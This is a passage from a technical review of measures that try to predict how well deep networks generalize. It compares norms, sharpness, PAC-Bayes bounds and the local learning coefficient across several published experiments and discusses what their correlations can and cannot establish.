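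More dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. The distance from initialization was negatively correlated with the gap when dropout or the learning rate varied, with a ψ of −0.833 for dropout and −0.718 for the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues checked whether weight decay was responsible by looking only at networks trained without it, but the correlation was still negative.

The results on SVHN were similar, with a Ψ of 0.517 for magnitude-aware sharpness. But when training on CIFAR-10 stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its Ψ fell to 0.256, while the path norm's Ψ rose to 0.345, the highest of any measure in that experiment. The conclusion that sharpness predicts best therefore applies to networks trained until they fit the data almost perfectly.

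The LLC was not among the more than 40 measures in this study. Lau and colleagues published their estimator four years later.

### A test for common causes

A measure can still have a high Ψ because it shares a common cause with the generalization gap. Suppose raising the learning rate lowers the gap and makes the loss surface flatter. Sharpness will then be related to the gap even if flatness has no effect on generalization. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish this case from one in which the learning rate reduces the gap through its effect on the measure.

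Their test picks two networks at random. V_μ records which of them has the higher measure, and V_g records which has the larger gap. The mutual information between V_μ and V_g is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They compute it with the values of some set S of hyperparameters known for both networks, written U_S, and divide by the uncertainty H about V_g that remains once U_S is known:

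Î(S) = I(V_μ ; V_g | U_S) / H(V_g | U_S)

A measure's final score is its lowest Î(S) over all sets S of at most two hyperparameters. The parameter count scores zero because depth and width determine it, so it adds no information once both are known.

| Measure | Lowest Î(S) |
|---|---|
| Noisy oracle (0.02) | 0.164 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.054 |
| Noisy oracle (0.05) | 0.050 |
| Spectral bound | 0.036 |
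| Path norm | 0.024 |
| pacbayes-orig | 0.023 |
| sharpness-orig | 0.022 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.013 |
| Inverse margin | 0.005 |
| Parameter norm | 0.004 |

These values are small even for the best measure. Magnitude-aware sharpness scores 0.174 when no hyperparameters are known, which corresponds to ordering 74% of pairs correctly. A value of 0.054 corresponds to about 64%, if each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap. Two hyperparameters therefore account for much of the measure's apparent success, but not all of it.

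The spectral bound scores well on mutual information because that metric ignores the direction of a relationship. Most of the bound's information concerns depth, and its score falls from 0.219 with no hyperparameters known to 0.081 once depth is known.

The test cannot completely rule out common causes. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if three or more hyperparameters influence both the measure and the gap, conditioning on two of them still allows the others to make the measure and the gap related. Conditioning on all seven would not help, because the mutual information and the remaining uncertainty would then both be zero by definition.

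### From the average to the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to Ψ because an average can hide complete failures. Suppose two measures are each tested on 100 changes of settings. Measure A gets 10% of the pairs wrong for every change. Measure B gets every pair right for 90 of the changes and every pair wrong for the other ten. Both are wrong 10% of the time, so both have a Ψ of 0.8. But B always fails under certain conditions, and a theory based on B would be false there.

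They argue that a theory of generalization is only as good as its worst prediction within the range of conditions it is meant to cover. They therefore defined an environment as one specific change of one hyperparameter, such as going from two blocks to three with everything else fixed. For each environment they computed the sign-error, the share of network pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change:

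sign-error = ½ · E[ 1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C) ]

G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks, C and C′ are their complexity measures, and sgn is the sign of a number. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. Random guessing gives an expected sign-error of 0.5 in every environment.

The experiment varied the learning rate (five values from 0.001 to 0.01), depth (two to six blocks), width (200 to 400 channels), training-set size (6,250 to 50,000 images) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each of the 1,000 combinations had ten networks with different random seeds. An environment is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, so it contains 100 pairs of networks. Counting each change in both directions gives 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs of networks.

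All the networks used SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay, and again stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01. At that point they made no errors on the training data, so the gap equaled the test error.

Many pairs had almost the same test error, and with 10,000 test images their true order was uncertain. Dziugaite and colleagues kept a pair only if a statistical bound gave at least a 50% probability that the observed order was correct. By their formula, this requires a difference of about two percentage points. They gave more weight to pairs with larger differences and dropped environments with an effective sample of fewer than 12 pairs. Jiang and colleagues did not filter pairs this way, so some of the errors in their scores may come from pairs whose test errors were too close to rank.

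### No measure beat a coin flip

Each of the 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one environment it predicted the wrong direction for every random seed.

This standard is harsh because a measure fails if it does badly in just one environment out of thousands. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation in an environment that keeps all 100 pairs, since a measure whose values had nothing to do with the change of settings would get every pair wrong only about once in 185,000 environments. But where the filter leaves only a dozen pairs, a measure can get them all wrong by chance far more often. Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect any theory to hold everywhere, so they also looked at each kind of change separately.

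Most measures correctly predicted that the generalization gap shrinks as the training set grows, and many did so in every environment. All 24 measures divide by the square root of the number of examples, but this doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the quantity they divide can also grow with more data. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms increased even after this division, mostly for narrow networks with only two blocks.

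When network depth changed, every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, and many failed in most of the environments, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. One of these, 1/σ′, is based on how much noise a network tolerates when the noise is scaled to each weight. It worked well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

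For width, only 328 of the 4,000 environments had generalization gaps that differed enough to pass the filter, because all the networks already had far more weights than they needed. In those 328, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. On average, the path norm and 1/σ′ did better than most other measures on CIFAR-10.

For the learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharpness measures did best and several norms had strongly negative scores.

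No measure was robust to switching between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Results were better on SVHN alone, where the path norm predicted the effect of depth correctly in every environment and several measures had low errors in 90% of environments. The remaining failures occurred in specific settings. For example, the depth failures of pacbayes-orig all involved the widest networks, the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set.

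The two studies also disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure much better than a coin flip for depth, even on average, while the path norm had a ψ of 0.934 in the earlier study. They suggest several possible reasons, including the noise filter, the different range of settings and the use of dropout in most of the earlier networks. In both studies, on average, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on tolerated noise do well, and spectral measures do badly.

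The 24 measures did not include any form of worst-case sharpness, so the worst-case test gives no direct evidence about 1/α′, which had the best Ψ in 2019. They did not include the LLC either.

The measures did better in a second experiment, in which Dziugaite and colleagues fitted one straight line from each measure to the size of the gap instead of ranking pairs. They chose the line that minimized the error in the worst environment. Many measures predicted the gap better than a constant did, and the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on tolerated noise were again among the best. So these measures contain some information about generalization that holds across settings, even though none reliably predicts the effect of every change.

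### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Small changes to the optimizer or the learning rate often have little effect on test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask whether the measures are as stable as test error. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training considerably alters its value or trend while the network's performance stays about the same.

One study trained ResNet-50, a network with about 50 layers, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The path norm behaved very differently under three common training methods, although the test error was similar.

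| Training method | Path norm as the training set grows | Path norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily | Near 500, then declines slowly |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Around 0.1, falling and then rising | Climbs from about 0.01 to 1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and a million and falls by four orders of magnitude | Drops quickly, then rises moderately |

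Their definition of the path norm divides by the square root of the number of examples. This division alone lowers the norm by a factor of 22 between 100 and 50,000 examples, so the decline by four orders of magnitude comes mostly from the weights.

These results fit the path norm's earlier scores in the study by Jiang and colleagues, where its ψ was lowest for the learning rate (0.049) and second lowest for the optimizer (0.153). Zhang and Louis changed those two settings but held depth fixed, and the path norm's good overall score had come mostly from depth.

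Linear regression suggests a possible cause. When there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the training method determines which one we get. Suppose it finds the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for some p between 1 and 2. Zhang and Louis cite their earlier result that the ℓ_r norm of this solution keeps changing in one direction as data are added if r is below 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is above it. For r = 1, it keeps changing if p = 2 but levels off if p = 1.2. The same norm can therefore change differently as data are added, depending on which solution training reaches. They suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but have not proved it.

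### Drift after the training data are fitted

The right-hand column of the table includes the period after training accuracy has reached 100%. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD reached 100% after about 27 epochs (passes through the training set) and Adam after about 114. From then on, the test error changed little, but the path norm kept falling slowly under SGD and rising under Adam.

Under Adam, the parameter norm, the distance from initialization and pacbayes-orig also kept growing after accuracy reached 100%, but under SGD they stayed roughly level. The inverse margin settled near a low value with both optimizers. Zhang and Louis suspect that the growth occurs because class scores keep increasing under cross-entropy, an effect that seems to be stronger with Adam. Stopping training at a fixed loss, as both earlier studies did, limits the growth but does not remove the difference between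 optimizers.

Zhang and Louis also constructed a case in which the scale of the weights changes but the function does not. In a network with a normalization layer after every trained layer, multiplying all the trained weights by a constant has no effect on the output. They prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and an adjusted weight decay. In their experiments on MNIST, increasing the growth rate raised the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude but hardly changed the test error.

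Different optimizers can find functions that generalize differently, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the function does. They object to measures that change a great deal while predictions and test error stay nearly the same. The experiment with rescaled weights supports this objection most clearly, because the rescaled networks compute the same function by construction. The comparison of Adam and SGD is weaker evidence, because two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions.

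### A score for instability

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then paired networks that had the same architecture and dataset and whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. For each measure, they took the median of |log C − log C′| over these pairs, where C and C′ are the measure's values for the two networks. The exponential of this median is the typical factor by which the measure differs between two such networks.

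| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| 1/σ′ | 1.3 |
| pacbayes-orig | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |

The product of spectral norms was far less stable. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it typically differed by a factor of about 10²³ between equally good networks, which is a factor of about three per layer over 50 layers.

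The example also shows that the instability score depends on how a measure is written. Squaring a measure doubles the difference between its logarithms but leaves every ranking unchanged, so it can make the measure look less stable without affecting Kendall's τ. The score also does not measure how much a measure varies between networks with different test errors, which matters when judging it. The parameter count gets a perfect score although it cannot distinguish between any of the networks in a group. Zhang and Louis accept that stability is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient.

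### Easy and hard datasets

A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the datasets, with MNIST the easiest and CIFAR-10 the hardest. It also fell at different rates as the training set grew, fastest for MNIST. But pacbayes-orig was nearly the same for all three datasets at every training set size, with either optimizer.

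Zhang and Louis found a similar result when they replaced some of the labels in a training set of 10,000 images. Pacbayes-orig rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam but stayed between about 12 and 13 under SGD, so switching the optimizer changed it much more than replacing labels did. As they replaced more labels under SGD, the path norm fell with a learning rate of 0.001 and rose with a learning rate of 0.1.

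This failure could easily go unnoticed in the earlier studies. Jiang and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 and SVHN separately, so a measure could get a high Ψ even if it didn't distinguish an easy dataset from a hard one.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks by compressing the networks first. Zhang and Louis found that the bounds' complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error. The original networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the bound may reflect the effects of compression more than the reasons the original networks generalize.

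### The marginal-likelihood bound

The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis did much better on these tests. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. With the datasets reduced to two classes, it stayed close to the test error, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, and fell with more data at about the right rate for each. It also rose steadily as the share of corrupted labels increased.

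Another test shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, because it does not use information about which pixels are neighbours. Its test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When each image had its own random shuffle, there was nothing left to learn, and the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. ResNet-50 does rely on neighbouring pixels, so even a shared shuffle raised its error from about 2% to 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%. Its path norm in these experiments ranged from 0.016 to more than 3,000, depending on the training method.

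The optimizer does not enter the bound's calculation, however, so the bound's stability under changes of optimizer does not count in its favor. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the Gaussian process behind the bound also leaves out feature learning, the way real networks adapt their internal features to the data. On some tasks, feature learning strongly affects how quickly the test error falls with more data. Louis also helped develop the bound, so tests by other groups would be useful.

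The bound's good results are some evidence that free energy, its main term, predicts generalization. But this is the free energy of the whole parameter space, so the results are not evidence that the LLC of a trained network does too.

Zhang and Louis did not test the LLC, although the estimator had been available since 2023. In their experiment with rescaled weights, the exact LLC would not change, but its estimate would fall as the weights grew if γ were fixed. The estimate would therefore be fragile too, unless the researcher adjusted γ to the scale of the weights.

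## Experiments that measured the LLC beside test performance

The large studies did not include the LLC, so evidence on how it relates to test performance comes from smaller experiments, most of which had another purpose. Lower LLC estimates went with better test performance in an image classifier and in small networks that learn arithmetic, but with worse test performance in some small transformers.

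### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and cross-entropy loss. To test whether training settings that supposedly favour simple solutions also lower the LLC, they changed one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Values | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 100,000 |
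| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | 15,000 with momentum, 50,000 without |

They varied the learning rate, batch size and L2 penalty, with and without momentum, and used five random seeds for each setting. That makes 46 settings and 230 runs, although their statement of computing resources lists 208 runs. At regular checkpoints they estimated the LLC and recorded the test accuracy and training loss.

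Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished the good settings from the bad ones. It was zero in most runs, so ranking them by test accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test error, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. A ranking by test loss could differ, because a network can classify more images correctly and still have a higher logarithmic loss if it is very confident in its mistakes.

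Lau and colleagues report curves over training, with 95% confidence intervals across the five seeds, but no correlation coefficient. They removed by hand the cases where the estimate was negative or the sampling chain diverged, which they say were too rare to change the curves. For each experiment, they set the sampler with one calibration run and used the same settings for every network and checkpoint. This makes the estimates comparable, but the settings may suit some networks better than others.

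If the order were perfect, the LLC would have a ψ of 1 for both learning rate and batch size. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.762 for learning rate and 0.570 for batch size, but those scores are averages over 729 groups of networks that differed in depth, width, optimizer and other settings. Lau and colleagues have only two groups for each of these hyperparameters, one with momentum and one without. They also kept the architecture fixed, so their experiments don't test the LLC on changes in depth, where the spectral norms failed most clearly.

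The L2 experiments are harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty goes with a lower LLC, but part of the decrease may come from the measurement. Training minimized the cross-entropy plus α‖w‖², whereas the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. The trained weights are therefore not a minimum of the sampler's loss, and the sampler can drift to weights where that loss is lower. For example, if the weight vector has length 10 and α is 0.01, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the trained weights has length 0.2. If that gradient stayed about the same over the 2,000 sampling steps, the drift would lower the loss by about 0.009 and the LLC estimate by about 40. A stronger penalty would enlarge the effect unless the weights shrank enough to compensate. The experiments on learning rate, batch size and momentum avoid this problem, at least once training has converged.

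### SGD and entropy-SGD

Lau and colleagues also compared two optimizers on MNIST. Entropy-SGD minimizes local free energy instead of training loss, so its solutions should have lower LLCs if the estimator works. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units 80 times with each optimizer, for 200 epochs, which brought the training error below 0.01%. Entropy-SGD's solutions did have lower estimated LLCs.

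The paper reports no test accuracy for these networks, so the experiment supports the estimator but not the link to generalization. The estimates also varied very little between repeated runs of the same optimizer, which makes it easier to compare optimizers but leaves little room for the LLC to explain why one seed gives a slightly better network than another. None of the ResNet18 results address that question.

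### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest. Networks often fit the training pairs early, do badly on the test pairs for a long time, and then abruptly improve on them. This late improvement is called grokking.

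Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their input, for p = 53, using 100 random seeds. They recorded loss and accuracy on the training and validation data, and estimated the LLC from the training data. The average LLC peaked while validation performance was still poor, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Its curve closely resembled the validation loss curve. Training accuracy had reached its maximum long before this fall and barely changed during it, so in this experiment the LLC estimate gave information about test performance that training accuracy did not.

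Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure that did as well as the LLC during the transition. The two stayed close until the end of grokking and separated only after validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network internally while making the loss steeper in the remaining directions. They take the separation as evidence that curvature alone does not capture complexity. However, it gave the LLC no advantage in predicting test accuracy, because accuracy was no longer changing by then.

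Even the weight norm can follow the test loss in this task. Researchers plotted it beside the LLC for a small grokking network, found that the two curves had almost the same shape, and concluded that both measures provide much the same information in that setup. This agreement isn't general, because in the later stages of training a transformer on linear regression, the LLC estimate fell while the weight norm rose.

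A grokking run contains essentially one event, the late drop in test loss. Any quantity that is high before the drop and low after it will match the test loss, and many quantities could do this. Repeating the run with 100 seeds shows that the match is reproducible but adds few new tests of whether the LLC predicts generalization.

### The early checkpoints

Cullen and colleagues cite similar results from a 2023 hackathon project, which estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints of a network trained on addition modulo 53. The estimates again seemed to follow the test loss, though a reader objected that the match was poor at the start. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but nothing in the LLC curve over the first five to ten checkpoints showed when the network began to generalize. The LLC estimate did start to climb faster, which the reader thought the falling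 training loss could explain.

That explanation is plausible because the weights are far from a minimum early in training, so the sampler easily finds lower losses nearby, which pulls the estimate down. As training proceeds, the loss has less room to fall and the estimate rises, even if the shape of the surrounding surface stays the same. The experimenters had tried to prevent this by letting the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient, but they still described estimates away from a minimum as ad hoc and sensitive to the sampler's settings.

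An early rise in the LLC curve may therefore reflect the training loss more than generalization. The later fall is better evidence about generalization because the training loss is close to zero by then.

### Memorizing and generalizing networks

The same project compared trained networks with one hidden layer of about 500 to 8,000 neurons. For networks that learned addition modulo a prime p, the LLC estimate, averaged over five runs per prime, grew almost exactly linearly with p. The experimenters then trained the same architecture on random tables that follow no rule except that a and b give the same answer as b and a, so a network can only memorize them. The estimates for these networks were higher and grew roughly with the square of p. For tables up to size 25, they were close to the number of entries the network had to memorize, apart from a constant. The pattern was less regular for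 larger tables, on which training converged less well.

This is the clearest case in which networks that generalize have lower LLCs at the end of training than networks that don't. But it compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, an easy kind of test that norms divided by the margin had already passed. A harder test would compare networks that had grokked with networks that had not, all trained on the same data.

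Cullen and colleagues make that comparison with exact formulas. Their network has 2p inputs, p outputs and K hidden units. For a solution that generalizes, their formula gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2, provided the network is not too wide and the solution has no special structure. For a solution that memorizes, they assume that the hidden units keep their random initial weights and that training changes only the output weights. If K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give the following values.

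| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower limit | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper limit | 27,136 |
| Generalizing | 80,896 |

The generalizing solution has a higher LLC than the memorizing solution under these formulas, although Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a basin with a lower LLC. One reason is that the memorizing formula includes only the pK output weights, while the generalizing formula also includes the 2pK input weights. Letting the input weights vary would probably raise the memorizing solution's LLC.

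The generalizing network may also use fewer than K distinct units. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by replacing K with an effective number of units, which lowers λ by 79 for each unit that drops out. With at most 343 effective units, λ would be below the upper limit for the memorizing solution, and with at most 35, below the lower limit too. The formulas alone therefore don't establish which solution has the lower LLC, and the evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from experiments.

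Their measurements also include a case in which the LLC does not follow test performance. For a fixed p, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width eventually generalized, so ranking them by LLC would mostly rank them by width. In the hackathon networks, the estimate depended less on size, but those networks had a different activation function and architecture. Comparing LLCs across architectures would require knowing which behaviour is typical.

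### Transformers in which the LLC rises

The relationship has the opposite sign in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC estimate and the test loss while training two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They also repeated the training with other seeds.

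"Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers" divided training into stages at the points where the LLC estimate levelled off. The estimate rose in some stages and fell in others, and most stages coincided with changes in what the network could do. The language model, for instance, first learned which words tend to follow which, then common phrases, and then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. When the estimate rises during such a stage while the test loss falls, the later checkpoint has a higher LLC but performs better on the test set.

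Hoogland and colleagues explain how this could happen by analogy with the Bayesian posterior, which can move from a simple solution with high loss to a complex one with low loss as the number of examples grows. A network might do something similar as it acquires more abilities during training. They stress that this is an analogy, since training steps are not the same as examples and SGD is not Bayesian inference.

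### A comparison of finished transformers

The opposite sign also appears across finished networks, not only across checkpoints of one run, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs, generated by a hidden vector of eight regression weights plus noise. The transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The hidden vectors came from a fixed list of M vectors. Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters for each of many values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of vectors.

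A transformer can solve the task by memorizing the list and working out which of its vectors best fits the pairs seen so far, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that works for any vector. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on new sequences that use vectors from the same list, but ridge regression does better on sequences that use new vectors.

With M up to 128, the fully trained transformers behaved as if they had memorized the list, and with M of 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. At the lower values of M, the LLC estimate rose with M, because a longer list takes more to store, and soon exceeded the estimate for ridge regression. Once M is large enough for this, memorizing has a higher LLC than ridge regression but a lower test loss on data from the training distribution.

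| | Memorizing the list | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate at intermediate M | Higher | Lower |
| Loss on vectors from the list | Lower | Higher |
| Loss on new vectors | Higher | Lower |

Of the two solutions, the one with the lower LLC generalizes better to new vectors but has the higher loss on the usual test. For M between 16 and 128, the transformers passed through both solutions in turn. Their loss on new vectors fell toward that of ridge regression before rising again as they specialized in the list.

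Carroll and colleagues' comparison uses a single LLC for ridge regression at all values of M, taken from transformers trained with very many vectors. The LLC depends on the data distribution, so the value at M = 64 might be different. The researchers expected the estimate for the memorizing transformers to keep rising with M, but it levelled off above M = 32, possibly because the transformers only partly implemented the memorizing strategy.

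Their result is still what we would expect from Watanabe's law when the solution with the higher λ fits the data much better. Grokking is different because both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. Carroll and colleagues note that the trade-off between loss and LLC cannot by itself explain a transition to lower complexity, although the smaller terms of the free energy might.

### One run and many networks

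A trend within a training run compares checkpoints of the same network, while a predictor of generalization has to rank different trained networks. The correlation can be positive in one comparison and negative in the other, even in the same data, as these invented numbers show.

| | LLC estimate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, early checkpoint | 60 | 2.00 |
| Run A, finished | 200 | 0.50 |
| Run B, early checkpoint | 50 | 2.10 |
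| Run B, finished | 150 | 0.45 |

Within each run, the LLC rises as the test loss falls. Of the two finished networks, the one with the lower LLC has the lower test loss. Pooling all four points would give a strong negative correlation, but only because training reduces the loss.

The rising LLC of a language model therefore doesn't show that the LLC ranks finished language models in the wrong order. It isn't evidence about the generalization gap either, because such models often see each text only once. Lau and colleagues trained a similar language model, with about 3.4 million parameters, on a single pass through 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text). By Watanabe's formula, a λ of half the parameter count, the value for a regular model, would add only about 0.0003 per token to the test loss. The actual λ is much lower, so its changes during training have a negligible effect through this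 formula, and almost all of the improvement in test loss comes from a better fit.

The falling LLC in a grokking run also supports only a narrow claim. The training loss hardly changes during the transition, so the LLC and the generalization gap can move together, and the run is a real example of the LLC falling as generalization improves. But it compares one network with itself, so it provides little evidence about whether the LLC would predict which of two networks trained with different optimizers or widths generalizes better.

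There is also some doubt about what the estimator measures at a checkpoint. The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum of the population loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that language model parameters are unlikely to be such minima, so it is surprising that estimation works at all. It suggests that the network may instead be near a minimum of a different loss that covers only the patterns it has learned so far. If so, a rising estimate during training might partly reflect how many patterns the network has learned, which would fit the stages that Hoogland and colleagues observed. They obtained stable estimates throughout training, but only when the localizing term γ was strong enough, and a strong γ also limits how much of the loss surface the sampler can explore.

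### No comparison on one set of networks

Testing whether the LLC predicts generalization better than older measures requires computing all of them for the same large set of networks and scoring them in the same way. A limited literature search found no study that does this for LLC estimates together with norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures.

The existing comparisons are incomplete. Cullen and colleagues plotted the Hessian trace beside the LLC during grokking, and the two agreed until the transition ended. In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that appeared in the LLC curve. This supports using the LLC to detect changes during training, but it doesn't show which measure better predicts a network's test loss once training is finished.

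Cheng and colleagues used the closest method, though they did not test the LLC. They tested 16 pairs of measures, each combining one of four forms of sharpness with one of four measures of complexity, on networks with different architectures, optimizers and datasets. They fitted a linear regression to the gap in loss, and they also calculated the Pareto contradiction rate, which doesn't require a formula for combining the two measures. For this rate, they compared only pairs of networks in which one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and so should have the smaller gap. The rate is the share of these pairs in which that network has the larger gap. The LLC could replace either measure in this test.

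They found that sharpness measured with larger perturbations often explained the gap much better than the curvature exactly at the solution, which sometimes failed to explain it. The choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian usually mattered much less. If the same pattern holds for the LLC, the estimate, which uses perturbations of finite size, could predict the gap better than the exact coefficient.

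Computing time probably doesn't prevent a direct comparison. The ResNet18 runs took 88 minutes on average on one graphics processor, including an LLC estimate at every checkpoint. At that rate, a grid of 2,187 networks like the one in the study by Jiang and colleagues would take about 3,200 hours, or much less with a single estimate at the end of each run. Choosing the sampler settings would be harder, because networks of different sizes need different ones. Using the same settings for networks of different depths and widths could make some estimates inaccurate, while tuning them for each network could introduce differences between the estimates that are unrelated to the networks' LLCs.

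## Whether the LLC adds predictive power, and what a correlation can establish

Without a direct comparison, the case for the LLC rests on correlations like the one in ResNet18, where training settings that lowered the LLC estimate also raised test accuracy. To conclude from this that a low LLC explains good generalization, we need several further premises:

- The training settings did not change the LLC and the test loss by separate routes.
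- The networks had the same training loss, so that a lower test loss means a smaller gap and not just a better fit.
- Networks outside the experiment would behave like those in it.
- The choice of sampler settings, such as the step size and the localizing strength γ, did not produce the result.

Any of these can be false even if the correlation is real.

### Two causal graphs

Jiang and colleagues draw two graphs in which an arrow means that one quantity affects another. In the first, a hyperparameter affects the complexity measure, which in turn affects the generalization gap. In the second, the hyperparameter affects the measure and the gap separately, with no arrow between the measure and the gap. Both graphs produce a correlation between the measure and the gap, so we can't tell from the correlation which graph is right.

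In the first graph, the hyperparameters give no further information about the gap once we know the measure, whereas in the second, the measure adds nothing once we know all the hyperparameters.

This problem has occurred with sharpness. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues report in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that Kaur and colleagues found in 2023 that higher learning rates reduce the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but that the benefit for generalization disappears at larger batch sizes. Batch normalization improves generalization without consistently reducing the eigenvalue. Varying only the learning rate, at a small batch size, could have produced a strong correlation between the eigenvalue and generalization without revealing either exception. Lau and colleagues varied one setting at a time in ResNet18 and did not study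 interactions, so their results don't rule out similar exceptions for the LLC.

The hyperparameters alone are also strong predictors of generalization. Jiang and colleagues ranked their networks by rules of thumb, such as "a larger learning rate generalizes better", without using the trained weights. These rankings had a ψ of 0.652 for batch size, 0.733 for learning rate and 0.969 for dropout. Adding up the rules for all seven hyperparameters would give a score with a Ψ of 0.588, higher than the 0.516 of magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the study. Similarly, someone who knows the learning rates of the ResNet18 runs could rank them about as well as the LLC did.

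The first graph cannot be literally true for the LLC. A network's gap depends only on the function it computes, and the example of a hidden unit with zero output weight showed that two ReLU networks can compute the same function, and so have the same gap, with different LLCs. The LLC could still explain generalization indirectly, if training tends to end at solutions with a low LLC and those solutions compute functions that suit the data. That is a claim about which solutions training reaches, and a correlation among trained networks tests only part of it.

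A more direct test would deliberately lower the LLC and keep everything else fixed. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why such experiments can mislead. Adding a penalty on a measure can make the loss harder to optimize, so training may fail for reasons unrelated to generalization. SGD may also already keep the measure low, in which case the penalty would make little difference even if the measure affected generalization.

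### Unequal training loss

The premise about training loss does not hold for the transformers whose LLC estimate rose during training, since their test loss fell mainly because they fit the training data better.

Stopping every network at the same training loss helps, but small differences in loss remain. Jiang and colleagues checked the loss on only 100 random minibatches, because repeatedly evaluating the whole training set would have taken too much computation. The remaining differences still predicted the generalization gap better (Ψ = 0.147) than the inverse margin (0.121) or the parameter norm (0.052) did.

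Differences in training loss could affect LLC estimates in particular, because cross-entropy becomes flatter as a network grows more confident in the right answers. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.01 at a loss of 0.01 and about 0.001 at a loss of 0.001. Longer training can therefore flatten the loss surface and lower the LLC estimate without changing how the network classifies any image. In the ResNet18 experiments, all the runs in a comparison had the same number of steps, and most training losses were close to zero. If the runs with higher learning rates had reached lower losses, this effect may explain part of the drop in the LLC.

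### Choosing the sampler settings

Researchers must choose a step size, a chain length, γ and often the temperature to estimate an LLC. Carroll and colleagues ran a calibration sweep, chose nβ = 30, a step size of 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, and used plots of the loss to decide how much of each chain to discard.

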